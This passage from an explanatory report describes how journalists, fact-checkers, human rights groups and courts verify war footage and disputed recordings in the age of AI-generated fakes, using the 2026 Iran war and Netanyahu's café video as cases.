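Next she looked for the place. A source had told her that the school stood beside a Guard naval base on Resalat Boulevard, so she spent about 30 minutes following that road on Google Earth and OpenStreetMap, looking for matching trees and building outlines. While confirming the spot, she found that someone on Telegram had already matched the trees, kerb and building to a satellite image, which sped up her work considerably. Two other researchers independently found the same coordinates.

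Tabrizy now knew where the building was, but not who had hit it. Some supporters of Iran's former monarchy blamed a misfired Iranian rocket and shared a picture of the supposed launch. The picture showed snow-capped mountains, which can't be seen from Minab, and another researcher traced it to Zanjan, about 800 miles away.

Better evidence came on 8 March, when Iran's Mehr news agency posted a seven-second clip of a missile hitting a building in the compound next to the school, according to GBH's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026). The investigative group Bellingcat published its analysis the same day. *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school* (Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, 2026) describes how Bellingcat's researchers compared trees, walls, power poles and cables in the clip with satellite images. They then estimated the time of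 day from the shadows, whose direction at a known place and date depends on the hour. Finally, they looked for signs of AI or editing and found none.

Bellingcat identified the missile as a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the fighting that has them. Mehr had an obvious interest in blaming the Americans, but others could repeat the comparison with satellite images without trusting Mehr. Frankel reports that the Associated Press (AP) separately worked out where the clip was filmed, using a flat-roofed building, power lines and vehicles.

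The clip doesn't show the strike on the school itself. Smoke is already rising from the direction of the school when the missile lands, and Bellingcat inferred that the same attack had probably hit both buildings.

### Deciding what to publish

Some checks end without an answer. Review of Journalism's *Newsroom Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* describes how the visual verification team at CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, examined a video that supposedly showed North Korean soldiers in Russian uniforms preparing to fight in Ukraine. The uniforms looked Russian and the speech sounded Korean, but the picture was poor and the whole clip took place inside a nondescript building. The video looked plausible, but the team could not confirm it because there was no landmark to match.

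One way to verify a clip is to find the person who filmed or posted it. David Michael Lamb of the CBC team says they rely on this more as visual clues become harder to find. A witness can explain what happened before and after the recording, but someone in a war zone may be unreachable or afraid to answer.

Editors treat doubt differently from the railway controllers who stopped trains in Lancaster. In January 2026 the New York Times rejected unverified pictures of Venezuela's captured president, Nicolás Maduro. Weatherbed's *How the experts figure out what's real in the age of deepfakes* quotes the newspaper's photography director as saying that even a remote chance of fakery, combined with unknown sources and inconsistent clothing, was enough to disqualify them. Under the threshold rule given earlier, if publishing a fake does 19 times as much harm as leaving out a genuine picture, an editor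 should drop any picture that is more than 5% likely to be fake, whereas the Lancaster controllers needed to be 99.9% sure.

Such caution can leave false statements unchallenged when the picture is evidence of a killing. After federal agents shot Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, Bellingcat published its findings as it made them instead of waiting a day to finish an article. Its founder, Eliot Higgins, says in CJR's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes* that the group expected false statements from the government and wanted to get ahead of them.

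Newsrooms also save time by trusting their suppliers, but they may then publish fakes that a supplier passes on. In early March, Dutch media reported that ANP, the country's largest news agency, had removed roughly 1,000 photographs related to Iran. The German broadcaster DW links the removal to journalists' suspicions that another agency, SalamPix, had supplied AI-generated images. Removing photographs in bulk is faster than examining each one, but it can also remove genuine ones.

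### Rules for choosing claims

CBC's core team has six to eight people, and one check can take them anything from a few minutes to several hours. BBC Verify has roughly 60 reporters, according to Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers*. Cunliffe-Jones estimates in *Fact-checking what matters* (2026) that fact-checkers face hundreds of thousands of false claims a day. If 60 reporters each finished four checks a day and did nothing else, they would cover 240 claims, or about one in 830 if there were 200,000 false claims a day, the low end of that estimate.

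Full Fact, the British organisation that traced the Minneapolis still image, says its team can review only a tiny fraction of what politicians, newspapers and social media users produce, which includes "millions upon millions" of posts (Full Fact, 2025). It favours claims that bear on a current public debate, might hurt people, or have reached a large audience. It also checks some claims because they illustrate a common trick, and others because Facebook or Instagram users flagged them.

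Reach is fairly easy to measure, but it can be a poor guide to what matters. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) studied 112 of Full Fact's checks. The item with the most recorded views, over 11 million, was an AI-generated picture of fictional characters at a protest in Turkey. A fake video of a British MP defecting to another party had only about 2,000 views, yet it came up at Prime Minister's Questions. Fact-checkers who chose by views alone would have skipped the MP video. They would also miss claims that spread through encrypted messages, where outsiders can hardly count views.

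Choosing by likely harm takes more judgement. Cunliffe-Jones's model has three main questions. Would the claim leave people with a substantially false understanding? Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm? Could they act on it, and would they want to? Fact-checkers answer these by considering 14 points, including the size of the audience and whether similar claims have circulated before. Doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison warned that such complex judgements could produce inconsistent results, so the Full Fact study included a review of its team's ratings.

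The answers also depend on whose harm the desk considers. The model often gives a low rating to false claims about foreign events because people at home can do little about them. The study cites a fake image of Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper on fire as one that viewers had no ability or reason to act on. But a similar fake clip spread while Dubai residents feared drone and missile attacks, according to TechBriefly's *BBC Verify U.S. Iran conflict sees record breaking deepfake content* (2026). A desk in the Gulf could reasonably check that clip first.

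By this model, 66 of the 112 items had little or no potential to cause specific harm, including more than half of those with at least a million views. That suggests Full Fact could have spent some of its time better. However, 24 of the 66 were rated low because too few people believed the claim, which fact-checkers may not know when they choose what to check. False claims with low ratings may still do harm if repeated exposure to minor fakes makes people trust genuine information less.

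Desks must also ask whether they can settle a claim. This saves them from spending days on a clip like the one of the supposed North Korean soldiers, but it favours footage with recognisable streets over footage from inside a cell or a basement. Full Fact doesn't publish every inconclusive investigation, so its published checks lean towards claims it could disprove and may leave out the most convincing fakes.

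### Clips with no original

Fact-checkers can often expose an altered video by finding the original recording. Readers can then compare the two and see, for example, that a politician's lips move differently in the original speech. A wholly generated clip has no original, so a reverse image search may find nothing, as it would for newly recorded footage.

In early March, Facebook users shared a clip of Iranian missiles hitting Tel Aviv, and one described it as verified. Atkinson (2026), in *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation*, reports that AAP FactCheck, an Australian desk, noticed a misshapen Israeli flag and warped solar panels. A reverse image search then led to an Instagram post whose caption included the AI prompt and a disclaimer that the video was for entertainment. The caption confirmed that the clip was AI-generated, but if the creator had left it out, AAP would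 have had to rely mainly on the flag and the solar panels.

The Indian fact-checker BOOM had already examined what appears to be the same clip. *Video Of Iranian Missiles Bombarding Tel Aviv Is AI-Generated* (Alphonso, 2026) based its finding on distorted solar panels and cars, and on AI detectors. BBC Verify found a fake Tel Aviv missile video in more than 300 posts. Desks repeat one another's work partly because they serve different countries and languages. Independent checks were valuable for the Minab videos, but a third or fourth desk adds much less once one has found the creator's own label.

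Matching the location may also become less useful for generated clips. Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions* warns that new video generators can imitate authentic places. (OSINT is open-source intelligence, or research with publicly available material.) If someone uses a photograph of a real street to generate a video of a missile strike, the trees and kerbs may match the satellite image even though the strike never happened.

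Henk van Ess, who builds verification tools, considers hybrids of real and fake content the hardest to spot. He gives the example of a genuine photograph of an atrocity in which someone changes only the badge on a soldier's uniform. The place, weather and shadows would all pass a check. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues, however, found altered video comparatively easy to rebut. Both can be right, because the videos in the study often used public speeches that anyone could look up, while the original photograph of the soldier might exist only on the forger's phone.

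Audio on its own is even harder to assess, because experts often cannot tell whether a voice came from software or a skilled impersonator. Fact-checkers can sometimes check the claim without settling that question. Many of the recordings in the Full Fact study used the prime minister's voice to announce invented charges or fines, and a fact-checker can find out whether the government has introduced a charge without knowing how the recording was made.

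The study lists the evidence that Full Fact used to judge whether AI was involved. Many checks used more than one kind:

| Evidence | Checks, out of 112 |
|---|---|
| Glitches, such as a soldier with three hands | 68 |
| Details that conflict with verified facts | 63 |
| No credible report of the event | 60 |
| Resemblance to earlier fakes | 47 |
| A watermark or written label | 36 |
| Word from the person or company concerned | 32 |
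| Expert analysis | 19 |
| The account's track record | 18 |
| The account's admission that it used AI | 11 |

Glitches are still the most common evidence that content is AI-generated, but fact-checkers find them less often as generators improve. A lack of news reports is persuasive evidence when the supposed event is enormous. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026) noted that no credible news organisation had reported a burning US aircraft carrier. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence when the supposed event is damage to one house in a town that few reporters can reach. Watermarks gave the strongest evidence, and in 13 cases only Google's SynthID software could read them.

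A generated clip becomes easier to expose once it has been online for a while. One video of a carrier had circulated since at least March, so it could not show an attack in September. Annie Lab's *Dated AI video used to falsely claim Iran struck Israeli airport* (2026) similarly found that a video of a supposed strike on Ben Gurion Airport had appeared online before a missile incident there. The first fact-checkers to examine a generated clip therefore have the most work to do, at the time an answer would be most useful.

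### What Full Fact's 24% measures

Full Fact and the University of Westminster published their study in October 2026. It covers articles that Full Fact published between 1 January 2025 and 31 March 2026, so only about the last month falls within the Iran war. The researchers searched the website for mentions of AI, added some articles from internal records, and removed irrelevant results by hand, which left 112 articles. Checks involving confirmed or suspected AI made up 24% of all Full Fact's checks in the period. The figure would have been 8% if the study had been done a year earlier.

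Full Fact said unequivocally that AI was involved in 33 of the 112 suspected cases, and was "almost certain", or close to it, in another 13. In the other 66, it used weaker language or didn't directly assess how likely AI involvement was. If the 112 articles make up the whole 24%, the unequivocal cases are about 7% of all its checks.

The share tripled, but the number of AI checks may not have. The figures imply that Full Fact published about 470 checks in the later period. If it published 700 in the earlier one, 56 of those (8%) would have been AI checks, and the number would only have doubled. The share also doesn't measure how common AI fakes are online, because Full Fact doesn't choose claims at random and gives extra weight to Meta's platforms. Its staff may also have become more likely to suspect AI and mention it.

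The share says even less about workload because it counts articles instead of hours. The effect on staff time depends on how long an AI check takes compared with any other check:

| Time for an AI check, compared with others | Share of checking time spent on AI |
|---|---|
| Half as long | 14% |
| The same | 24% |
| Twice as long | 39% |
| Four times as long | 56% |

Any row in the table could be right. The invented announcements followed a template that staff could learn to recognise, so checking them should be quick. Checking a realistic clip from a war could take all day and produce no article, so it would not be counted in the 24%. Some AI checks must also have replaced other work. The person who checked the fake Burj Khalifa picture might otherwise have spent the morning on an old video with a false caption.

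The finding is still good evidence that a substantial part of what Full Fact publishes now concerns AI. To measure how much staff time this work takes, Full Fact would need time records like those suggested earlier for child abuse investigators, including time spent on abandoned checks.

### Old footage and obvious fakes

Much of the false material about the war is made without AI. In October 2026 people were sharing a video of a 2020 fire at a market in the United Arab Emirates as a strike on Israel, according to Full Fact's *Video of 2020 market fire in UAE reshared as strike on Israel* (2026). People also shared a video that month as footage of American strikes on Iran. Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’ includes fake and old* (2026) found that it mixed clips from Lebanon and Gaza with fake content, so a single post required several separate checks.

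Some clips resurface repeatedly. Full Fact has seen footage of a 2015 warehouse fire in China passed off as the war in Ukraine in 2022, then as Tel Aviv in October 2024 and again later. The second and third checks should take little time because fact-checkers have already identified the footage, much as investigators can use a hash to recognise a known file without reviewing it again.

Eurovision News Spotlight's *On the digital frontlines of the Iran-Israel war*, about the earlier war of June 2025, estimates that journalists have about 30 minutes after a major event to find genuine eyewitness video before unrelated old clips flood in, and that AI content is helping to shorten that time. Tabrizy needed about 30 minutes to search just one road.

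Barbara Whitaker, AP's verification editor, told Digiday that most of the increase in AI-generated material she had seen, particularly during the Iran war, was low-quality "AI slop" that is easier to recognise. She said the better fakes are a growing problem because old signs such as extra fingers have disappeared. AP checks them with the same methods as before, but the work has become harder.

Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch gives a similar account in Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes*. His investigators can quickly dismiss obvious fakes. The growing number of them slows the team's work but has not fundamentally changed how it examines possible war crimes. WITNESS, a human rights group that specialises in video, received an unprecedented number of requests for forensic checks during the war. Some of the disputed pictures were genuine ones that people had called fake.

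None of these organisations has published how many hours it spends on old footage, crude AI and realistic AI respectively. Three of the four main items in AAP's March round-up were AI-generated, and the fourth showed a port fire from 2021. At Full Fact, about three-quarters of checks over the 15 months involved no suspected AI, but many of those would have been about politicians' statements rather than images. The balance probably varies widely between desks, and even from week to week.

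### Less footage, fewer satellite pictures

Fact-checkers have also lost material for reasons largely unrelated to fakes. Michigan Public's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) reports that in early March the American broadcaster NPR used pictures from the satellite company Planet to show that the Minab attack had hit a clinic and other buildings as well as the school. In April, Planet stopped releasing daily imagery of the Middle East.

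Older pictures can still help establish where someone filmed a video. The school's brightly painted walls, for example, were visible on Google Earth eight years before the strike. But older pictures can't show whether a building is still standing. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the Guardian, says the restrictions significantly delay verification.

Alison Killing of the Financial Times told CJR that reporters covering Syria and Ukraine often had large amounts of footage of a single incident, while far less came out of Iran and Gaza. She attributed the shortage partly to people realising how dangerous such footage is to anyone committing abuses. The shortage also makes realistic fakes harder to identify. A lone clip looks suspicious if a strike normally produces 50 videos, but it proves little either way when one or two is normal.

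Platforms have also cut some of their support. Digiday reports that Meta discontinued its fact-checking programme in 2025, but Full Fact's study still lists the programme as a source of claims, so it evidently did not end everywhere. According to the study, major platforms restrict researchers' access to audience data, which makes it harder to choose claims by how many people they reach.

### Whether AI tools save as much time as fakes cost

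Fact-checkers also use AI, mainly to find claims. Full Fact has software that searches news and speeches for statements worth checking, and between 2023 and 2025 Full Fact tested an Arabic version with members of the Arab Fact-Checking Network. *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (Full Fact, 2026) reports that 13 of the 15 organisations surveyed said the tools significantly sped up their work. Before the trial, only one organisation typically spent less than an hour a day monitoring the media. Afterwards, eight could extract claims from interviews and speeches in under an hour.

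These results are encouraging, but they come from the tool's developer and rely on users' own estimates. Only 15 of the more than 25 organisations that used the software completed both surveys, and those that found it useful may have been more willing to answer. The tools supported more than 145 published checks over four months, or roughly six per organisation if 25 were using them.

Monitoring software saves time on finding claims, but realistic fakes add time to checking them. If the software cuts a desk's monitoring from three hours a day to one, a single generated clip that needs two extra hours of checking uses up that day's saving. On a day without such a clip, the desk gains two hours. The software may also find more claims, which helps the desk choose better but doesn't give it more people to check them.

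A watermark reader can show within moments that a clip is AI-generated, if the generator left a watermark and the fact-checkers have access to the reader. General chatbots can create more work for fact-checkers. Grok, the AI model built into X, wrongly labelled a genuine picture from Minab as old for hours, and the Spanish broadcaster RTVE had to publish a correction of Grok's claim.

Google cut its funding in 2025, and the Arab network's members lost access to Full Fact's tools before the war began. Rawan Damen, who heads the organisation that runs the network, says the members' specialists have gone back to doing the work by hand.

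## Genuine footage dismissed as fake

During the Iran war, fact-checkers also had to defend real footage that people called AI-generated. Anyone can make that accusation about a recording in one sentence, without examining it. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted three videos to show that he was alive, and each prompted new claims that the footage was fake.

### The café video

Rumours that Netanyahu was dead or wounded built up from 9 March 2026. After he gave a press conference by video link on 12 March, social media users pointed to a blurry still in which he seemed to have six fingers on one hand as a sign that the footage was AI-generated. The apparent sixth finger was the bulge of his palm. On 15 March he posted a video from a café on the outskirts of Jerusalem, where he joked about the rumours and held up both hands.

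Iranian state media had already aired the rumours, and many of the people who now doubted the video were ordinary X users. One account posted that day that a detection app had rated the video 96.9% AI, according to IBTimes UK's *'They Say I'm What?'*. Grok called it a deepfake. Users also complained that the coffee in Netanyahu's cup never moved and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. The OECD's automated incident monitor recorded the video as a suspected deepfake in an AI-written entry, *Suspected AI-Generated Video of Israeli PM Netanyahu Sparks Misinformation Concerns* (2026).

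Reuters verified the video's location and date on the day Netanyahu posted it. Lubell and Elwelly (2026), in *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead*, report that the agency matched the interior to file pictures of the café and confirmed the date from several photos and videos of the visit that the café had posted that Sunday. Two days later, Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, matched the café's beams and shelves to those in a designer's video from September 2025.

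The forensic results took longer and were less clear. GetReal Security, a deepfake detection company, found no signs of AI. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results but established that the screen showed a date in 2026. The Indian fact-checker BOOM sent the clip to the human rights group WITNESS, which passed it to three independent teams. Chowdhury (2026) reported in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* on 20 March, five days after the video appeared, that none of the teams had found significant evidence of AI manipulation.

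The argument continued when Netanyahu posted an outdoor video on 16 March. Viewers noticed a ring that seemed to vanish from his finger, and a Community Note (a correction written by X users) called the footage fake. The next day he appeared with the American ambassador. Tuquero reports that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. That count starts before the café video and presumably includes jokes and corrections, so it doesn't measure how many people believed the rumour.

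### What a 96.9% score means

The app was the detector from Hive, the company with the Homeland Security contract described earlier. As with the flags in the 10,000-item queue, the chance that Netanyahu's video was fake depends on how common fake videos are as well as on the detector's score. Many people read the score of 96.9% as that chance.

Suppose the score is accurate for an even mix, so that if half of all videos were synthetic, 96.9% of those with this score would be synthetic. The score then favours "synthetic" by 96.9 to 3.1, or about 31 to 1. Bayes' rule combines this with what was known beforehand:

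odds of synthetic after the score = odds before the score × 31.

| Share of such videos that are synthetic | Chance that one scoring 96.9% is synthetic |
|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 1% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

Nearly all videos on a head of government's official account probably show the real person, so the bottom two rows fit this case best. In the 1% row, a video with this alarming score is still 76% likely to be real.

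Even 31 to 1 may overstate the detector's reliability. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) suggests that a filter or light edit blurred the café's background and set off the detector. WITNESS's experts thought a phone's portrait mode had probably caused the blur. In the audit's tests, Hive flagged none of 15 real war photographs, but it flagged 27% of them after an AI tool improved the lighting and blurred the background. When an AI tool changed what the photographs meant, Hive flagged nine or eleven of the 15 (the audit gives both figures).

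On those results, Hive is only two or three times as likely to flag a seriously altered photograph as a lightly retouched one. If 1% of such pictures were seriously altered and the rest lightly retouched, a flagged picture would have a 2% or 3% chance of being seriously altered. These figures are rough because the test used few pictures and no video, but they show how much the chance that a flag is correct depends on which genuine items the detector checks.

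Someone who wants a real picture to be fake could also keep trying detectors until one labels it AI. Blachez and colleagues ran the 15 real photographs through five tools, which wrongly called them AI 13.33% of the time on average. ScamAI alone mislabelled six, so at least 40% of the photographs got an "AI" verdict from at least one tool. *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) reports that other tools did clear the café video.

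Bayes' rule also helps explain why further evidence convinced some people and not others. Someone might have thought there was a 10% chance that the video was fake, then raised that to 78% after seeing the score. If the café's own photographs are 1,000 times as likely to exist if the visit happened as if it didn't, they lower the chance of a fake to about 0.3%. But a person who thinks the café was helping with a cover-up would expect those photographs whether or not the visit happened, and so stays at 78%. A second and third video from Netanyahu's office would change that person's estimate very little too.

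### The liar's dividend in experiments

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) traces the term "liar's dividend" to a 2019 article by Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron. The term means the advantage a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake when people know that convincing fakes exist. The café video is an unusual example because the man in it wanted people to believe it. In a more typical case, from Ghana's elections, a vice-presidential candidate claimed that an authentic recording of his own campaign speech was doctored.

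Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such claims work in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each main party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most read about it, but about 3,500 people in two of the experiments watched a video.

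Some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others read an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as fake news or the video as a deepfake. In one version the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another he or she blamed political opponents. Participants were then asked whether they would support the politician, defend them, vote for them or give them money.

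Falsely calling a story misinformation worked well against written stories. In the first experiment in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who read a false claim of misinformation. Even supporters of the other party became more favourable to the politician. The claims did better than an apology and at least as well as a plain denial, so part of their effect may come simply from denying the story.

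Against video, the claims produced no reliable gain in support in three of the four comparisons. The exception was the version blaming opponents in November 2022, which gained the politician about two-thirds as much support as it did against text. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in early 2021. But the experiment also came just after heated midterm elections, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the elections or the greater awareness of deepfakes mattered. The wording may also have played a part, because it is easier to believe that a written story is wrong than that somebody went to the trouble of making a fake video.

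All of this predates the video generators that now make realistic clips from a line of text. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tried again in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, most of them students. Each participant watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech and was asked to imagine finding it online with a claim that the speaker was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake.

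This time, falsely calling a real video a deepfake helped the politicians. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, they scored 4.39 and 4.07 after claiming the video was a deepfake, and 2.97 and 3.01 after apologising. Participants who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think the clip had been manipulated.

The result is less conclusive than the gap suggests. A politician who apologizes admits to being drunk at work, which would lower anyone's rating, and Grohmann and colleagues did not include a comparison group that saw no response. Participants' belief that the clip was manipulated explained only about a sixth of the gain. The two sets of experiments therefore don't quite contradict each other, since calling a video fake may be little better for a politician than staying silent but much better than confessing.

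### Expert time spent on real recordings

WITNESS set up its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 to give fact-checkers, journalists and human rights groups access to forensic specialists. In its pilot, about 40 experts analysed dozens of suspicious clips and investigated six important cases in depth, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) reports that about one-third of cases involved authentic media that people had falsely called AI.

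That third includes claims from confused members of the public as well as political actors, so the share of deliberate lies is smaller. It also covers only the material partners chose to send in, which is probably the hardest and most important. WITNESS does not appear to have published a running total of cases or a usual turnaround time. The five days between the café video and BOOM's article are an upper limit on the turnaround for one very prominent case.

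Real recordings probably take up more than a third of the experts' time. Wojciak and anlen of WITNESS write in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (2025) that building a positive case that something is authentic is far harder than showing that it is fake. If a third of the recordings are real and each takes twice as long as a fake one, real recordings use half of the experts' time. If each takes three times as long, they use 60%.

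Wojciak and anlen describe a leaked phone call in which Bolivia's former president Evo Morales supposedly planned to disrupt an election. The force received only a recording of the leak playing on another device. A native Spanish-speaking linguist helped confirm that the voice was Morales's by analyzing its rhythm and grammar. In another Bolivian case, one team made an AI imitation of a businessman's voice to compare with the disputed call. Neither method would help much if the speaker had few public recordings or used a language that none of the experts spoke.

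A video presented in legal proceedings against protesters in Georgia was flagged as AI, and experts had to explain that the flag was a response to some blurring and a red circle that an editor had added. WITNESS reports that some of the most advanced detection tools failed to give reliable results in 36% of cases, for reasons such as heavy compression or a lack of suitable training data. Some experts did not take on files whose quality was too low (anlen and Wojciak, 2025, *TRIED*).

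Human rights groups have started asking the force to check their footage before anyone has challenged it. Sam Gregory, who runs WITNESS, told Chowdhury that the groups assume people will call any damning evidence AI-generated. This is sensible, but it means experts now spend time checking recordings that perhaps nobody would have disputed.

### Why proof costs more than the accusation

One clear fault or a watermark can expose a fake, but a recording without faults could still be a good fake. Someone defending genuine footage therefore has to establish where and when it was filmed, and often has to explain every oddity that viewers point out.

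People who think a video is fake can always find another oddity in it. Tal Hagin, a verification analyst, told Chowdhury that when people learn they were wrong about a detail such as the six fingers, they "just move straight to the next so-called piece of evidence". In the café video, they moved on to the coffee, a pocket that seemed to jump and stains that disappeared at a cut. People can allege a flaw in a moment, but explaining it may take an hour, and an explanation of compression is much less appealing to share than the allegation.

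Dashti, writing about international criminal trials, points out that a claim that footage is fake can delay proceedings, force the other side into expensive expert disputes or slightly weaken the evidence, even if the judges reject it. A full forensic examination may need the original file, the device, platform records, specialist software and an expert witness. Well-funded institutions can often afford this, but local journalists, victims' representatives and witnesses may not be able to.

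Netanyahu had to do very little himself to show that the clip was genuine. A news agency already had pictures of the café, its owners published their own, and up to five forensic teams examined the clip without his having to find them. The three teams that WITNESS used may overlap with the others. Reuters had settled the question before most of the forensic work was finished, so those specialists might have done more good on footage that nobody else could confirm was real.

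Someone who films a missile strike at night from a window has few of these advantages. The neighbours may not have filmed it. Messaging apps strip out the data that shows when a clip was recorded, and many detectors look for faults in faces, so they are little help with footage of an explosion. To prove the clip is genuine, the witness may also have to give investigators their phone and name, which could put the witness in danger.

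An editor who follows the rule described earlier drops any picture that is more than 5% likely to be fake. The witness's clip starts at 3%, so the editor would use it. If somebody then posts a false detector score like the one for the café video, the same calculation puts the chance of a fake at 49%. To get back under 5%, the witness needs further evidence that is at least 18 times as likely to exist if the clip is real as if it is fake. The café's photographs would have been more than enough. If the witness has no evidence that strong and cannot get expert help, the editor leaves out a genuine recording of an attack, even though nobody has shown anything wrong with it.

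Nobody seems to have counted how often people dismiss genuine footage as fake. Gregory says in WITNESS's *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026* (2026) that denials put the burden on human rights and humanitarian workers to prove that an event took place, and he mentions people who denied scenes from the floods in Valencia, Spain. In Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026), the researcher Alberto Fittarelli says, "Verifying everything is incredibly exhausting, and not everyone can afford doing it." Neither source gives figures for recordings that witnesses held back or editors rejected.

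### Whether false denials fail anyway

A sceptic could answer that most of these denials fail once somebody finds other evidence. Reuters confirmed the café video in less than a day, and the experts identified Morales's voice despite the poor recording. In a further experiment, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno found that a fact-check could eliminate the support a politician gained by falsely claiming something was fake. Gregory himself told Chowdhury that AI still can't invent just any scene in a real place and make it convincing and fully consistent. That should make a real video with many checkable details fairly easy to defend.

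This seems largely right among people who verify claims professionally. No credible news organisation concluded that Netanyahu was dead. If the denials were meant to hide something, they backfired, because they drew reporters to the café and led people to collect far more evidence of his visit than they otherwise would have.

The public may not see a correction. Participants in the fact-check experiment were shown one, but online the correction competes with the rumour, and in Netanyahu's case Grok and the Community Notes supported the rumour. A denial that fails after a week may also have lasted long enough to influence an election held on the fourth day.

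The argument also depends on there being other evidence. There usually is some for footage of a prime minister in a public café, and often for footage of a large airstrike in a city, where satellites and several phones may have recorded the damage. There is often none for a beating in a cell, where one prisoner's phone may hold the only recording and the other witnesses are guards with a strong motive to call it AI-generated.

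## Disputed recordings in court

If a prisoner's recording of a beating reaches a courtroom, the guards' lawyers can call it AI-generated. Unlike a fact-checker, a court can question witnesses under oath, punish people who submit forgeries and order someone to hand over a phone. But judges rarely have forensic staff, so they depend on whatever examination the two sides can pay for.

### How a recording gets into evidence

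Before a jury can see or hear a recording, the party offering it (the proponent) must authenticate it, which means showing that it is what that party says it is. In American federal courts, Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard for this, requiring only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the recording genuine. The jury, not the judge, decides whether it is genuine, after the other side (the opponent) has had a chance to challenge it.

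Suppose a witness says she recognises the voice on a recording, but the judge thinks there is only a 30% chance it is genuine. If a reasonable juror could believe the witness, the recording meets the standard for authentication, and the jury will normally hear it.

In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a dispute in Virginia over a settlement, the defendant said that a recorded phone call was a deepfake. A federal court held a hearing and accepted the recording because someone who knew the defendant's voice identified it. The case is one of several in the May 2026 agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules. Daniel Capra, a law professor and the committee's reporter, comments that this standard is too low for deepfakes because they can fool people who know the voice. The woman in Kansas who called the police,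 for example, had mistaken a fake voice for her mother's.

The rules rely on judges to screen disputed exhibits, lawyers to cross-examine witnesses and juries to decide what is real. But in the Florida State experiments that Legal Theory Blog summarises, people with legal training were no better than anyone else at telling real items from synthetic ones.

### Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield

In this California civil case, the plaintiffs submitted videos that appeared to show a person named Geri Haas making statements. The judge compared two of them with a third video of Haas and found that the accent, rhythm, gestures and facial expressions were very different. In the disputed videos, the speaker talked in a monotone, did not pause where people normally pause and chose odd words, and the mouth movements did not match the speech. The plaintiffs also submitted pictures from a Ring home security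 camera in which a man appeared in colour against a black-and-white background, and the judge concluded that somebody had added him.

The file data also conflicted with the plaintiffs' account. According to an article reproduced in the agenda book, the data for one video listed an iPhone 6 as the recording device, but their account required features that did not exist before the iPhone 15.

The judge dismissed the whole lawsuit in 2025 as a punishment and a warning to others. Capra accepts that the threat of dismissal may deter many people, but he thinks this was one of the worst deepfakes ever made. The third video probably helped the judge more than any single flaw in the deepfake, because it showed how Haas really spoke. Without it, the judge might have wondered whether the flat voice belonged to a nervous witness.

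The judge suspected other exhibits too, but wrote that the court lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to establish whether they were authentic. Dismissing the case made that work unnecessary. A court can do this only after finding that a party submitted at least one fake. If that finding is wrong, a plaintiff whose genuine video looked odd after compression could lose an entire claim, not just one exhibit.

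### United States v. Hernandez

An informant in Texas gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later asked the court to dismiss the case and gave no explanation. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, and the details came out in open court at the sentencing on 21 January 2026. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established that generative AI produced the false material. An informant could also mislead investigators with a staged scene or an old recording of somebody else.

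A stricter version of Rule 901 would not have prevented the indictment. Federal evidence rules mostly don't apply before a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to charge someone with a serious crime. The investigators and prosecutors who received the material from their own informant were best placed to check it before the indictment.

### When someone simply says "deepfake"

In most of the other cases Capra describes, somebody called a recording fake with little or no evidence. *State v. Amyda* began when a woman in Iowa received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand. Police never recovered the device that made the video and could not establish the file's history.

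The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a defendant who argued that a video might be a deepfake but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated it (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). The court held that a woman's detailed identification was enough to authenticate the video, even though she had been asleep and nobody could explain how it was made.

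New York's highest court was more suspicious of this kind of evidence in another recent case. The majority wrote that deepfakes had made matching a video's details to a witness's knowledge "a more suspect form of authentication". The agenda book quotes the two dissents. Judge Singas objected that the court now required an expert to answer a deepfake claim that rested only on someone's "technical savvy". Judge Troutman asked how anyone could disprove an unfounded accusation if circumstantial evidence did not count.

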